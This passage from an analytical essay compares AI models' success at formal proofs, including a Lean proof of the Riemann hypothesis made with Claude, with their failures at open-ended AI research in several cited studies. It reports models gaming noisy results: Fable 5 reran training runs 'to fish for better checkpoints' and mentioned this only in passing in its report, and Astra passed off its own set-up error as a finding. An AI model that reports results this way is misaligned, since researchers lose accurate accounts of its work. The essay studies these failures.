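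GRPO tests many decisions in each attempt, so this isn't a literal count of the attempts it needs. A model that already tends to make sensible choices can also improve from weak evidence. But long projects are harder to learn from because the value of one decision depends on the others. Larger fins may help with a heavy motor and hurt with a light one, so their average effect can be close to zero even though the right choice matters in every case.

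Checks along the way make this easier. A team can test the parachute before building the rocket, and run a program's tests after each change. With a simulator, a trainer can also save a half-finished design, continue it in two ways from the same point and compare the results. Both remedies work only for effects that show up soon. For example, testing the booking service on its first day won't reveal that nobody will understand the code in two years.

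When a check comes too late to use for training, expert judgement usually replaces it. A reviewer can mark down a confusing design immediately, either directly or with a rubric, but the training signal is then limited again by what reviewers can recognise and put into words.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann had set aside in 1859. He found the proof with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how it was released as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, without a conventional paper. The next day, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein reported that all four of his machine checks had finished without errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the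 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). One of them used a second checking program, written independently of Lean's own.

This is the strongest case so far of a model contributing expert reasoning that it could not have copied. The internet contained no proof of the hypothesis. Williams mentions a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, which other mathematicians had seen privately for months and are still working through. But a model is unlikely to have drawn on a private draft, and the draft can't explain the route that Alpöge and Claude took.

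Alpöge's account of the work describes who contributed what. The proof is based on an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov for a simpler relative of the problem. Stepanov's argument uses a function that equals zero many times over at the same points, a property called multiplicity. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this property. Alpöge had a simplified setting in which two different ideas fitted together, and he steered the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. He and Claude first found a substitute for a single zero, then for a double one. Claude proposed reaching higher multiplicities with a long chain of "theta lifts", and suggested how long the chain should be. Each lift turns one highly symmetric function into another and adds to the multiplicity. By then, Alpöge says, the work had moved into areas of mathematics that he had not mastered.

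So a person chose the direction, and the model did much of the reasoning that followed, including steps the person could not have supplied. An earlier result, described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), involved less guidance. A staff member challenged an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but did prove that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros of the zeta function satisfy it; the previous best was 41.6%. The proof drew on decades of published research, and two mathematicians at the company checked it.

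The announcement and the checks concern only the proof, so they don't settle how the model learned to produce it. The proof shows that a system trained by some mixture of methods can go beyond its demonstrations, but it can't show how much of that ability came from training signals.

The finished proof also has the same fault as Riemann's paper, on a much larger scale. A computer can check every line, but the check doesn't explain why anyone would try a chain of theta lifts. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove outright. Unlike Riemann, though, a mathematician who works with a model can keep the entire conversation. Claude later compiled a dated timeline of the discovery, starting on October 6 with a first version of Stepanov's argument. If Anthropic has kept the working files, it has something close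 to a complete record of how a major theorem was found, including the dead ends, and could use it to train later models, which would then be learning from demonstrations again.

### Research that models could not finish

The results for research projects from the same months are much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new way to train language models. The researchers chose a recent human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the method, each got a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, but no internet access.

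GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. The 15% accounts for Sol's method slowing down training. Without that adjustment, the figure is 35%. Sol's gain seems to have come from older methods it had access to.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random differences between them. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its report. Reporting the best of ten runs of a useless change overstates the result by about 1.5 standard deviations on average.

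Lack of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably read about the human method in training, but neither matched the original result. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. To make a correct idea work, a model also has to tell whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because the code had a mistake.

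In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, two research questions. The human papers on these questions were still unpublished, so that the models would not already know the answers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote complete papers, but the researchers who had worked on the original questions rejected both. Among other failings, the agents responded uncreatively to flaws in the research design, judged poorly what deserves publication, and had trouble abandoning approaches that weren't working. A second model, run with different software, failed in the same ways.

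The agents' trouble with dead ends fits the argument that published work leaves dead ends out. It doesn't confirm that argument, because the agents also lost track of their instructions and budgets, which could happen in any long task.

Models show a similar pattern on ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do and graded their work by the standard for employees. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about those models. An experienced researcher would suspect the set-up first, but finished papers show little of this habit because researchers fix such mistakes before they write.

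In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to improve by judging its own work.

### Does exact checking explain the difference?

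Models may do well at Lean proofs and badly at research papers because a computer can decide whether a proof is correct but not whether a paper is worth publishing. The rockets and the AlphaFold program fit this explanation, as does Hong and colleagues' finding that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

But a numerical score isn't enough. Epoch AI's training task had one, and the models still failed. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Backlist, a site that lists papers, summarises NanoGPT-Bench, a test in which coding agents recovered only 9.3% of the progress that people had made over several months and mostly adjusted existing settings. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* credits people with the deep contributions to the speedrun, such as Muon, a new way of updating a network that cut the training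 time by 21%.

However, the scores differ in quality. Lean rejects a wrong proof every time, so a model gains nothing by resubmitting it. The result of a training run varies by chance, so a model can get a better score just by repeating the run. Lean also checks each step, while a disappointing training run doesn't show whether the fault lies in the idea, the code or the settings. And a training run takes hours of expensive computing, which limits how many ideas a model can try. A more precise explanation is therefore that models do well where checks are exact, cheap and detailed.

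This version is still incomplete, because different models can get very different results with the same check. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes another race, to train a network that recognises small pictures. Its testers ran each solution 200 times, which reduces the random error of the average by a factor of about 14. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly shortened the training schedule, whereas Fable introduced new ideas. All three were scored the same way, so the difference must come from the models or how they approached the task.

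A good check also doesn't guarantee that training on it will produce better ideas. *Trend 6 — RSI for ML research itself*, a summary of conference papers, describes *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, in which a computer ran the model's research ideas and scored the results. A search that repeatedly varied the best ideas beat human experts on two tasks. But with reinforcement learning on the same kind of score, the number of sampled ideas that were one of two stock solutions rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 of 128 later. This looks like the loss of variety that lowers pass@k in mathematics, and it would do more harm in research, where the stock solutions are the ones people have already tried.

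The comparison between mathematics and research is also unfair. Mathematicians and companies announce the problems that models solve. Williams describes OpenAI releasing 706 results at once in October 2026, with none of its failures included. Epoch AI instead picked one task in advance and reported the result. An expert guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while the research agents worked alone. A proof also counts even if nobody can read it, whereas reviewers would reject a research paper of 17 million unexplained lines.

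A fairer test would compare research agents working alone with agents helped by an expert who, like Alpöge, only chose the direction. If the agents with an expert succeeded, the main obstacle would be choosing what to try, which is also the stage that project records cover worst. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggests that more targeted training might overcome agents' limits in creativity and judgement, but that limited computing power and the need for real-world experiments could still slow progress.

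Exact checks do seem to help with some choices of direction. In the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude could not prove what the staff member had asked for and ended up with a related theorem instead. A formal proof showed that the theorem was correct. People could tell that it was also worth having only because mathematicians had spent decades trying to raise the same percentage.
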